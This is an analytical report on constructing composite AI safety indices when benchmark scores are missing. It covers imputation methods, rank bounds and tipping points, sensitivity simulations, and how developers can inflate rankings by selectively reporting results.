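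The index applies the IRT curve to a model's whole score on a benchmark instead of its chance of passing one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow curve, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

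Epoch AI gives each AI model a single number and a 90% credible interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how far a model's ability is above or below a test's difficulty. Qwen would just meet that minimum with its CAIS scores. But Epoch's statistical model would have to estimate 18 independent numbers from the 47 scores in the CAIS table, whereas it estimates several hundred from the 1,324 scores in Epoch's own data.

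Gaps in the Epoch data are not random either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that coverage of smaller models is "spottier" because the organisation prioritises the most advanced ones. This should do little harm, since the reason is on record and is unrelated to hiding results. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, scores for 14 of the benchmarks come from developers, which is a more serious concern because developers may have left out bad scores.

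The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The single number still predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But the errors have a pattern. Some Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Partly for this reason, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the model to four abilities.

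### Does safety have one underlying ability?

A single scale is much less plausible for safety. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too, but there is no strong reason to expect a model that refuses to help with weapons to be honest as well.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this in the largest study of its kind. They ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total, used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, and looked at how those abilities vary together. The 134 models with complete data went into this last step. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation. Three explained 77%:

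- **Refusal strictness**: how readily a model refuses requests, including harmless ones.
- **Truthfulness**: how well it avoids false answers.
- **Contextual harm**: a factor shared by a benchmark of harmful requests and one about health questions.

The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so a model's refusal score does not help estimate a missing truthfulness score.

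Some benchmarks are even negatively correlated. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that only look dangerous. Models that did well on it tended to do badly on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a very strict model had excellent refusal scores and no result on OR-Bench-Hard, renormalization would give it an excellent score there too, although its real score would probably be poor. The versions of IRT that Kang and Epoch AI use wouldn't solve this, because they require every test to get easier as ability rises. At best, they could treat OR-Bench-Hard as almost unrelated to the other benchmarks and predict an ordinary score.

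Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes a composite much more consistent. They combined OR-Bench-Hard with the two refusal benchmarks and tried to recover the resulting ranking from only 25 questions. The rank correlation with the full result was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it.

A safety index shouldn't reverse its excessive-refusal score just because the composite then behaves well statistically. The reversed composite measures strictness rather than safety, so a model can improve its score by refusing harmless questions about cleaning products. It is usually more sensible to report strictness and excessive refusal separately, and to estimate a missing score only from components that measure the same thing.

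The CAIS tests may have a similar conflict. Across the eight models, MASK scores and TextQuests Harm scores have a correlation of −0.50, so models that better resisted pressure to lie tended to do more wanton harm in text games. With only eight models this could easily be chance, but the correlation doesn't support the idea that the six tests measure one ability.

### Scores missing not at random

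None of these methods corrects for scores that are missing not at random unless the builder adds an assumption about how the missing scores differ from the published ones. In the earlier example of ten models, where the published scores average 80 and the hidden ones 40, mean, regression and hot-deck imputation would all fill the gaps with values near 80. Multiple imputation would do so several times, giving a spread that doesn't include the true value. IRT would leave out the hidden results and rate the models only on the scores their developers chose to publish.

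Abayomi and colleagues mention two kinds of statistical methods for such data: *selection models*, which describe how the chance of a gap depends on the missing score, and *pattern-mixture models*, which let missing and observed scores follow different distributions. Both need information that isn't in the table. In the simplest version, the builder applies a fixed penalty to each estimate, assuming that hidden scores are worse by that amount. Qwen's estimate under mean imputation is 71.7, and a penalty of more than 8.1 points would move Qwen from sixth to seventh.

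## Testing whether the ranking survives the gaps

The six estimates of Qwen's missing red-teaming score run from 56.3 to 90.9 and put the model anywhere from fifth to seventh. Only running the test would show which estimate is closest, but the builder can still find out how much the ranking depends on the missing score. The quickest check is to calculate bounds, which show how far the missing score could move a system. The builder can then calculate tipping points, the scores at which the order would change. A simulation takes longer because it varies the treatment of gaps together with the other choices made in building the index.

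### Bounds

The builder calculates the composite score twice, once with the best possible score in every gap and once with the worst. A red-teaming score of 0 would give Qwen an average of 46.9 and third place, and a score of 100 would give it 63.6 and seventh place. Its *rank interval*, the range from its best possible place to its worst, is therefore third to seventh.

When several systems have gaps, the builder needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each one. If low scores are safe, then

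best place of system s = 1 + number of rivals whose U is below Lₛ

worst place of system s = 1 + number of rivals whose L is below Uₛ

For a fully tested system, L and U are equal, but its place can still depend on another system's missing scores. Depending on what Qwen would have scored, Grok could be third or fourth, GLM fourth or fifth, Gemini fifth or sixth, and DeepSeek sixth or seventh. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Mistral keep their places in every case.

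Adding Meta's Muse Spark, which has no scores, would make the ranking much less certain. Its average could be anything from 0 to 100, so it could rank anywhere from first to ninth, and every other model's worst possible place would drop by one. Even Claude's place would then be uncertain. This is a good reason to leave a system with no scores out of the ranking.

The logic comes from economics. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes the study of *partial identification*, which asks what the data and believable assumptions can establish when they don't pin down a single answer. According to *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), Manski first derived worst-case bounds in 1990, using only the lowest and highest values an outcome could take. Missing outcomes are also the subject of the first chapter of a later book by Manski (2003),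 *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. For an average over a group, the calculation starts from

full average = share observed × average of the observed + share missing × average of the missing

and puts the lowest and then the highest possible value in place of the last term. In the earlier example of ten models, where five published scores average 80 and five are missing, the average for all ten must lie between 40 and 90. That range includes both of the true averages considered there, 80 and 60.

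Manski distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. Asking Qwen more questions on the five tests it took would make those scores more precise, but the bounds on its composite score would stay 16.7 points apart until it had a red-teaming result.

### Tipping points

Bounds treat a score of 0 as seriously as a score of 70. A tipping point helps readers judge which possibilities matter, because it is the missing score at which two systems would tie:

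tipping score = (rival's composite − the system's weighted total without the missing component) ÷ w

where w is the weight of the missing component. For Qwen and Gemini this is (57.68 − 46.93) ÷ (1/6) = 64.5.

| Rival | Qwen is behind if its score is above | Tested models above that score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8 | 7 of 7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 45.5 | 5 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.5 | 5 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.8 | 3 of 7 |
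| Mistral Large 2512 | 134.0 (impossible) | 0 of 7 |

The last column is a rough guide to plausibility. To pass Grok, Qwen would have needed a nearly perfect score on a test where the best model got 41.5, so third place can be dismissed. Qwen probably belongs behind Gemini, since only GPT-5.5 and Claude scored below 64.5. It is about equally likely to belong ahead of DeepSeek or behind it. Fourth place remains possible because Qwen did well on HarmBench, but, as noted earlier, none of the seven known scores would have given it the published fifth place.

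A report can also give tipping points in its text. In their slides on a European index, *Robustness Assessment for Composite Indicators* (2006), Huergo and Saisana state that France will not fall below sixth place if the expected number of PhD students, 7,200, is right. The equivalent here would be "Qwen ranks behind Gemini unless its red-teaming score is below 64.5". A sentence like this stays true after somebody runs the test, and readers can then apply it to the new score.

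### A large gap that doesn't matter

In the Future of Life Institute's ranking of companies, Meta's gap is much bigger than Qwen's. Meta lacks four of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, where reviewers gave it a D-. Suppose the correct grade could be anything from an F to an A+.

Current Harms counts for a sixth of Meta's overall score of 1.32. Since FLI appears to round its letter grades down, the D- stands for a number between 0.7 and 1.0.

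- With an F (0), Meta would lose at most 1.0 ÷ 6 = 0.17 points and score 1.15.
- With an A+ (4.3), it would gain at most (4.3 − 0.7) ÷ 6 = 0.60 points and score 1.92, or 1.93 allowing for rounding in the 1.32.

Meta is fourth either way, between Google DeepMind in third with 2.01 and Z.ai in fifth with 0.88. Even if FLI rounds to the nearest letter instead, so that a D- could be as low as 0.35, an A+ would raise Meta only to about 1.98. Meta would still need a domain grade of about 4.5 to catch Google DeepMind, and the scale ends at 4.3.

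So Meta's fourth place doesn't depend on its missing benchmarks, though it could still depend on other things, such as which experts FLI chose.

A tiny gap in the data can matter more than this one if two overall scores are close enough. Z.ai leads Alibaba by 0.88 to 0.87. With equal weights, Qwen's missing red-teaming score makes up 1/324 of Alibaba's overall score. If reviewers turned test results into grades in strict proportion, the best and worst possible results would put Alibaba's overall score 4.3 ÷ 324 = 0.013 points apart, which is more than Z.ai's lead. Reviewers don't grade so mechanically, but the scores are too close to read much into the order of fifth and sixth.

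### Simulation

Bounds and tipping points hold the weights and the formula fixed. Those are judgement calls too, and a system might keep its place when one of them changes but lose it when two change together. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed testing composite indices in two steps. The builder first runs an *uncertainty analysis*, recalculating the ranking many times with different defensible choices to see how much each system's place varies. A *sensitivity analysis* then identifies which choices caused the variation.

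#### The audit of the Global Innovation Index

The JRC's audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index shows the method at full size. Lagüera González and colleagues varied three things at once:

- **Missing data.** They left the gaps alone, as the index does, or filled them in one of two ways. One was expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing values and re-estimating how the indicators are related. The other was the average of the 10 most similar economies.
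- **Formula.** They combined the seven pillars with an arithmetic or a geometric mean.
- **Weights.** They drew the pillar weights at random. Each of the five input pillars got between 10% and 30% of the input half of the index, and each of the two output pillars got between 40% and 60% of the output half.

They ran 5,000 simulations, each with a random combination of these choices. For each economy, they reported a 90% interval, which leaves out the most extreme ranks. The interval was less than 10 places wide for 85 of the 139 economies, but more than 20 places wide for seven. For 73% of economies, the published rank was fewer than three places from the median simulated rank.

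| Economy | Published rank | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei Darussalam | 88 | 33 |
| Seychelles | 75 | 29 |
| Madagascar | 120 | 26 |
| Botswana | 87 | 24 |
| Malawi | 125 | 23 |
| Bahrain | 62 | 21 |
| Ghana | 101 | 21 |

The audit's conclusion lists a different set of five sensitive economies, and only Brunei and Madagascar are also in this table. The detailed results are probably more reliable.

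Gaps explain part of the pattern. According to the auditors, most of the economies sensitive to the treatment of missing values lack a rather large share of their data. Seychelles and Malawi had only just met the index's coverage minimums, after missing them the year before. Weights and the formula also matter. When the auditors held the weights fixed and changed the formula and the treatment of gaps, Botswana was the only economy whose overall rank moved by more than 20 places.

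Up to 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals that wide. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the improvement to the stricter minimum of 66% coverage in each half of the index. That is good evidence for coverage rules in an index with dozens of indicators.

The audit's one weakness that matters for AI is that none of its 5,000 runs represents a government that withholds a figure because it is bad. Both ways of filling the gaps predict a missing value from the available data, and leaving the gaps alone does so implicitly. More runs wouldn't help, because the interval reflects only the possibilities the auditors put in. If a builder has coded a score as withheld or unknown, the simulation should also include some much worse values, up to the bound itself.

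#### A small version for the CAIS table

With eight models and one gap, a builder can try every combination of options instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the options are the six estimates of Qwen's score from the previous section, seven sets of weights (equal, or with one of the six tests counting double) and two formulas. One formula is the ordinary average. The other is the root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging them. Like the geometric mean, it makes a single terrible result count for more, but it avoids the zeros that the geometric mean would give DeepSeek and Mistral. These options give 6 × 7 × 2 = 84 rankings.

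| Model | Published place | Range from bounds | Range over 84 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 3–4 | 2–3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview | 5 | 3–7 | 4–7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5–6 | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 6–7 | 5–7 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Qwen comes sixth in 42 of the rankings, seventh in 27, fifth in 12 and fourth in 3, so its published fifth place depends on a fairly particular set of choices. These counts are not probabilities, since a different list of estimates would change them.

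For the sensitivity analysis, the builder can calculate how much of the variation in a system's place comes from each choice:

share due to a choice = variance of the average place under each option ÷ variance of the place over all rankings

The estimate of the missing score accounts for 70% of the variation in Qwen's rank, the weights for 10%, and the formula for less than 1%. The remaining fifth comes from how these choices combine.

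GPT-5.5 and Grok swap places whenever the virology test counts double, whatever score Qwen gets. Their order depends on how much weight someone gives to help with dangerous biology, and more testing would not settle that.

#### Removing data at random

Another kind of simulation deletes existing data and checks whether the ranking holds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmark Health Index*, though they ranked benchmarks rather than models. They scored 158 benchmarks using results from the technical reports of 117 models, then removed some of the models at random and recalculated everything.

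| Models removed | Rank correlation with the full ranking | Top 10 benchmarks that stayed in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.996 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 0.972 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 0.926 | 7.6 |

The ranking degrades gradually as scores are randomly deleted, which is reassuring about gaps that arise by chance. But this is little evidence about deliberate gaps, because random deletion doesn't imitate the selective reporting that Zhu and colleagues themselves blame for damaging trust in benchmarks. A tougher test would delete the worst results first.

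The correlations also make individual benchmarks' positions look more stable than they are. Removing 60% of the models moved benchmarks by an average of 27 places. Some of that movement probably occurred because benchmarks with too few remaining results dropped out, which shortened the list.

### Ties and tiers

If the checks show that two systems could easily change places, the publisher should declare a tie or sort the systems into tiers rather than rank one above the other. FLI could reasonably list Z.ai and Alibaba as joint fifth, for example, and still rank Meta alone in fourth.

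Some indices set their tiers by fixed thresholds. The European Innovation Scoreboard, for example, sorts countries into groups such as "Strong Innovators" and "Emerging Innovators". According to ACA, a European association for academic cooperation, Malta became a Strong Innovator for the first time in the 2026 edition, and Croatia dropped to Emerging Innovator. Such groups are easy to understand, but they still create false precision at the thresholds, because a country just above one may hardly differ from a country just below it.

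It is better to draw the lines where the order never changes. In the 84 CAIS rankings, four tiers never mix:

1. Claude Opus 4.7
2. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3
3. GLM 5.1, Qwen3.6-max-preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro
4. Mistral Large 2512

I think this list is a fairer summary of the table than the published places from one to eight.

However, overlapping rank intervals don't prove that two systems are tied. GLM ranks between fourth and sixth and DeepSeek between fifth and seventh, but GLM is ahead of DeepSeek in all 84 rankings. Their intervals overlap only because other models move around them. The builder should therefore compare each pair directly. GLM beats Gemini in 72 of the 84 rankings, and Gemini beats DeepSeek in 78, so even within the third tier some differences are more dependable than others.

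Bounds can also mislead if a publisher puts all systems with overlapping ranges into one tier. Qwen's range, from third to seventh, overlaps with the places of Grok, GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek, so Grok and DeepSeek would be treated as equal even though both have complete scores and are 13 points apart. When only one system has a gap, it makes more sense to number the others in order and list the incomplete one separately with its range.

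### When the bounds are too wide

People often object that bounds are too wide to be useful. A reader who wants to know how safe Qwen is may be dissatisfied with "somewhere between third and seventh". According to Manski, this objection is the main source of controversy about partial identification. Some researchers are comfortable reporting a range, but many report exact figures even when their assumptions are weak. Manski calls this "incredible certitude" and blames incentives, since scientists get credit for strong findings and the public likes simple answers. One variety is "dueling certitudes", where different assumptions lead to contradictory predictions. An example would be if one publisher reported Qwen's average as 56.3, using renormalization, and another reported it as 62.1, using one form of hot-deck imputation, without explanation.

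Even wide bounds on a missing score can settle much of a ranking. The eight CAIS models form 28 pairs, and the order of 24 is certain even without Qwen's red-teaming score. Whatever that score is, Qwen is less safe on this index than Claude and GPT-5.5, and safer than Mistral.

A builder can also narrow the bounds by adding assumptions one at a time. Manski calls the tradeoff the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

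| Assumption about Qwen's missing score | Possible scores | Qwen's average | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100 | 46.9–63.6 | 3–7 |
| Within the range of the seven tested models | 41.5–90.9 | 53.9–62.1 | 4–7 |
| No safer than its average on the other five tests | 56.3–100 | 56.3–63.6 | 5–7 |
| Equal to its average on the other five tests | 56.3 | 56.3 | 5 |

The assumption in the second row is weak. The third is true of six of the seven tested models, all except GPT-5.5, so it is reasonable but could be wrong. The last row is renormalization, and its assumption isn't exactly true of any of them. Readers can stop at whichever row they still believe, whereas a single published figure gives them only the last row's result.

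A range can also be enough to make a decision. A cautious buyer can plan for Qwen's upper bound of 63.6 without believing it is the true score. Someone choosing between Qwen and Gemini learns that the index can't show which ranks higher, and that it is worth asking for a red-teaming result first. That one result would settle all four pairs that are still uncertain.

The bounds are too wide to rank systems that have very few scores. Anthropic reported results for three of the nine responsible-AI tests in Stanford's table, more than any other developer, yet with equal weights its bounds would be 67 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap would be 89 points for the two developers that reported one result, and the full 100 for the four that reported none. This is a reason not to rank these developers on those tests at all, because an estimate that looked more precise would have almost no data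 behind it.

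## How developers gain by choosing which results to report

The checks in the previous section treat the missing scores as fixed. But a developer that runs its own tests can withhold scores, and if it knows how an index handles missing scores, it can work out which ones to withhold.

### The best move under each rule

Most rules replace a missing score with some value, explicitly or implicitly. If a developer cares only about its rank, it gains by withholding any score worse than that value.

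Renormalization treats a missing score as if it equaled the average of the developer's published scores. Withholding the worst score raises that average, and withholding the next-worst raises it again, so a developer gets the highest index score by publishing only its best result. If the index requires k scores, the developer does best by publishing its k highest.

Under mean imputation, the index builder replaces a missing score with the other systems' average on the same test, so the developer withholds any score below that average. With regression or item response theory, the builder predicts the missing score with a statistical model, so the developer withholds any score below the prediction it expects. The developer has to guess more about that prediction than about an average, but the good scores it publishes usually raise the predictions for those it withholds.

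Under the common subset, by contrast, one missing score removes the test for every system. The developer therefore withholds a test on which its rivals do relatively better, even if its own score is good. If it scores 90 and the leader scores 98, and the two are tied on every other test, removing this one moves the developer from second place to a tie for first.

Worst-case scoring is the only one of these rules that rewards developers for reporting every result, because no real score can be lower than the one the index fills in for a missing result. Under a coverage minimum, a developer that expects to come last can avoid being ranked by publishing too few results.

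The CAIS results can illustrate how much these moves could matter, although CAIS ran the tests itself and xAI had no say in which of Grok 4.3's scores appeared. Suppose xAI could withhold up to two of Grok 4.3's six scores, while the other six fully tested models kept all of theirs. A lower average indicates a safer model, so xAI would gain by withholding the highest scores.

| Rule | Best move | Scores withheld | Grok's average | Place |
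|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalization | Report only the best scores | Agent Red Teaming, Machiavelli | 34.65 | 1 |
| Mean imputation | Withhold scores worse than the others' average | Agent Red Teaming, MASK | 40.7 | 2 |
| Common subset | Withhold tests on which rivals do relatively better | Agent Red Teaming, MASK | 36.0 | 1 |
| Worst-case scoring | Report everything | None | 47.1 | 3 |

Under renormalization, Grok would take first place from Claude Opus 4.7, which averages 34.80. Grok's coverage would still meet the European Commission's 65% minimum. If a single score were enough, xAI could publish only the TextQuests Harm result, and Grok would average 3.9.

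To work out which results to report under mean imputation or the common subset, xAI would need to know roughly how its rivals had scored, so the last developer to publish has an advantage.

### How much the choice is worth

If a developer has ten test scores drawn independently from the same normal distribution and publishes only the best five, its expected average rises by about 0.74 standard deviations. This is the average of the expected values of the five highest scores, which are 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations above the mean.

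A developer that publishes the best eight of its ten scores hides the two lowest, which have expected values of −1.54 and −1.00 standard deviations. All ten expected values sum to zero, so the other eight sum to 2.54 and average 0.32. If the standard deviation is 15 points, publishing only the best eight scores raises the developer's average by about 5 points, and publishing only the best five raises it by about 11.

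Tests are rarely independent, because a system that does well on one often does well on others. If every pair of tests has the same correlation ρ, then

gain = gain with independent tests × √(1 − ρ)

A developer can gain by choosing which scores to report only if its scores differ across the ten tests. These differences shrink as the correlation between tests rises, because more of the variation then raises or lowers all ten scores together.

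| Scores published out of ten | Gain, ρ = 0 | Gain, ρ = 0.5 | Gain, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Best 3 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Best 5 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Best 8 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Best 9 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Correlation also affects how far a given gain moves a system up the ranking. With independent tests, strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out, so complete ten-test averages differ little between systems, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A gain of 0.74 would then put an ordinary system ahead of 99% of rivals that published everything. Publishing the best five would put it ahead of 76% of them if the correlation were 0.5, and 64% if it were 0.8.

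Selective reporting therefore benefits developers most when the tests measure unrelated things, as safety tests often do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, which is close to the case in the table's first column.

The calculation assumes that all ten tests have the same average score. If the builder averages raw scores and some tests are easier than others, a developer can gain even more by publishing only the easy ones.

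If every developer published only its five best results, some would gain more than others. A system that scores 70 on every test gains nothing by choosing, while one that scores 95 on half of them and 45 on the rest raises its average from 70 to 95. Selection therefore favours uneven systems, including those with a few severe weaknesses, which a safety index should be especially good at catching.

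### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also choose which version of a model to report results for. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models using people's votes on which of two anonymous answers is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

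"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Including the separate vision leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

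A rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of several ratings is usually too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One got 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

They also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27. The simulated gain depends heavily on the standard deviation assumed.

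Arena, which runs the leaderboard, made the same criticism in its reply. It called the simulation's spread arbitrary and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also correctly pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise.

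Arena also argued that it is good to help developers find their best version. This is reasonable if the chosen version is better and is the one people can use, but Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guaranteed the leaderboard version matched the public one. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after release, which helps correct lucky scores. Arena also won't stop a public model's test once it begins, and it keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, and Arena shares those results only with them,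 so the public can't see how many versions failed.

#### A different version for each test

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

A developer can raise its scores without leaving any out, by reporting the best result from several versions of a model on each test. With five versions whose scores vary independently, this raises each score by an average of 1.16 times the standard deviation of scores across versions. Even worst-case scoring would not penalise the developer, though no single version had achieved all the reported results.

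### Choosing flattering tests

Several studies have measured how much someone could improve a system's rank just by choosing the tests. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then ranked the methods on subsets of the data.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could come in the top three |
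|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Papers in the field typically report results on three to six datasets. Roque and colleagues estimate that a paper using six datasets instead of three is about 40% less likely to name the wrong method as best, but that even with six, most methods could appear to be among the top three.

Methods with uneven results benefited most from the choice of datasets, as expected from the arithmetic. TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, yet it was possible to choose up to six datasets on which it came out best. The rank of ETS, an older statistical method, varied much less.

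Language benchmarks show a similar but smaller effect. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared more than 55 models using their scores on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Six different models came first across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, so the choice of tasks could change the winner, but only among those six.

They also looked at Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs. The model that ranked first overall in their comparison did not rank first on any of the five tasks, so its developer would have had no first place to report if each developer had published only its best task.

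*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of each data series. The method beats the standard one on each of twenty carefully chosen datasets, but does badly over the whole archive.

These studies show how someone could cherry-pick results, but not whether developers have done so. Roque and colleagues count even a random choice of datasets as cherry-picking if the datasets aren't representative.

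### What developers report at launch

The results that developers publish with a new model matter because outsiders need time to check them. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), developers report most scores for the leading models, and independent checks arrive weeks or months later. By then, a launch-day ranking may already have influenced people's opinions of the models.

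*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of the 56 benchmarks it studied appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases included the general knowledge test MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. Only three included BBQ, a test of social bias, and the others included no bias test from among the 56.

OpenAI, for example, reported a BBQ result for GPT-5 in August 2025, but the list has none for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have withheld a bad result, switched to a test it considered better, or stopped running BBQ.

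Developers can also choose safety tests that nobody else reports. AI News points out that GPT-5.2 was the only model in Stanford's comparison with a published result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the result, but readers couldn't use it to compare GPT-5.2 with its rivals.

Index builders can adopt these choices without noticing. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks that five developers featured in their launch reports and kept those that at least two had used. This rule is sensible for an audit of influential benchmarks, but a safety index that used it would leave out any test that nearly all developers preferred to avoid. The index's coverage would then look better, because scores on those tests would not count as missing.

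### Health plans that stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence that bad results discourage disclosure comes from American health insurance. In the late 1990s, health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care through their own networks of doctors, sent quality data, such as childhood vaccination rates, to a national committee each year. Each plan could decide whether to make its scores public.

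Danny McCormick and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and the advocacy group Public Citizen checked whether an HMO's published scores predicted whether it would stop disclosing them the next year. Of the 329 HMOs that disclosed scores in 1997, 161 (49%) stopped in 1998. Of the 292 that disclosed in 1998, 67 (23%) stopped in 1999.

In 1998, the odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for the lowest-scoring third of plans as for the highest-scoring third, and in 1999 they were 5.7 times as high. Public Citizen's *Low Quality HMOs Hide Performance Data from Public* (2002) describes the worst plans as at least three times more likely to drop out. That probably overstates the 1998 result, because odds aren't the same as probabilities. For example, if 33% of the best plans had withdrawn, odds 3.6 times as high would mean 64% of the worst plans did, about twice as many.

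Even so, this is stronger evidence than any available for AI safety. The researchers knew how each plan had scored before it stopped reporting, so they could tell what sort of plan withdrew. They couldn't see the withheld scores, but a plan's quality is unlikely to change completely in a year.

A second study, by Joseph Thompson and colleagues, similarly found that a health plan's performance was closely linked to whether it released its results, according to The Commonwealth Fund (2003), which paid for the research.

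David Himmelstein, one of McCormick's co-authors, noted that withdrawals could also raise the average published score while care stayed the same or got worse. An AI safety index could show the same false progress from one edition to the next.

### Business schools that choose their rankings

An unreported result isn't always a bad one, however. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, visited the websites of 240 American business schools in 2012 and found that about 65% mentioned at least one ranking.

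The highest-ranked schools were the least likely to do so. Schools that *U.S. News* ranked from 26th to 50th were 66 percentage points more likely than the top ten to mention one of five major rankings. For schools ranked below 75th, or not ranked at all, the gap with the top ten was just over 30 points.

Luca and Smith think the top schools may be *countersignalling*, or showing confidence by not advertising. A famous school may also have little to gain from advertising, since applicants already know it is good.

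Schools further down the rankings were selective about what they showed. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the *Princeton Review*'s unranked list of good business schools, but 30% of the schools that *U.S. News* left unranked did. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72% left out unflattering details, for instance by writing "top-ranked program" when the ranking covered only one region.

The number of rankings made this easier. Fifteen schools made the top ten of at least one of five major rankings, so a school that did poorly in one could look for a better result in another. AI developers have far more benchmarks to choose from than schools had rankings.

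The comparison is imperfect because anyone could look up a school's missing rank elsewhere, whereas a developer's unpublished test result may exist only inside the company. Leaving a rank out of an advertisement is less serious than withholding the data.

### Why readers don't punish silence enough

In theory, hiding bad results shouldn't work. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers would treat silence as bad news, and that this would push nearly every seller to disclose. Economists call this *unraveling*.

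Suppose ten developers have scores of 10, 20, 30, up to 100, and readers know that every developer has a result. If nobody publishes, readers expect the average, 55, so the five developers with higher scores gain by publishing and do so. Readers now expect 30 from the five that are still silent, so the developers with 40 and 50 publish too. That lowers the expectation to 20, and the developer with 30 publishes. The expectation then falls to 15, and the developer with 20 publishes. Only the lowest-scoring developer is still silent, and readers can work out its score.

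Mean imputation reverses this process. The five developers below 55 withhold their scores, which raises the published average to 80. The developers with 60 and 70 then gain by withholding too. As more developers drop out, the average rises to 90 and then 95, until only the developer with 100 publishes and the index gives all ten developers 100.

Sceptical readers estimate a developer's missing score from the other developers that didn't report one, whereas mean imputation fills it in with the average of the published scores. Worst-case scoring assigns the lowest possible score from the start, which readers in the theory come to assume only at the end.

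Real markets rarely unravel completely, as the health plans show. The theory assumes that disclosure costs little, that readers can verify the results, and that they know a result exists. The last assumption is especially doubtful in AI. When many developers haven't run a test, readers can't distinguish them from a developer that ran it, did badly and withheld the result.

The theory also assumes a single measure of quality. With dozens of tests, almost any developer has a good result to publish, and readers may not notice what is missing. Poets&Quants (2026) reports a study in which business programmes absent from up to three major rankings still attracted plenty of interest, as long as they did well elsewhere.

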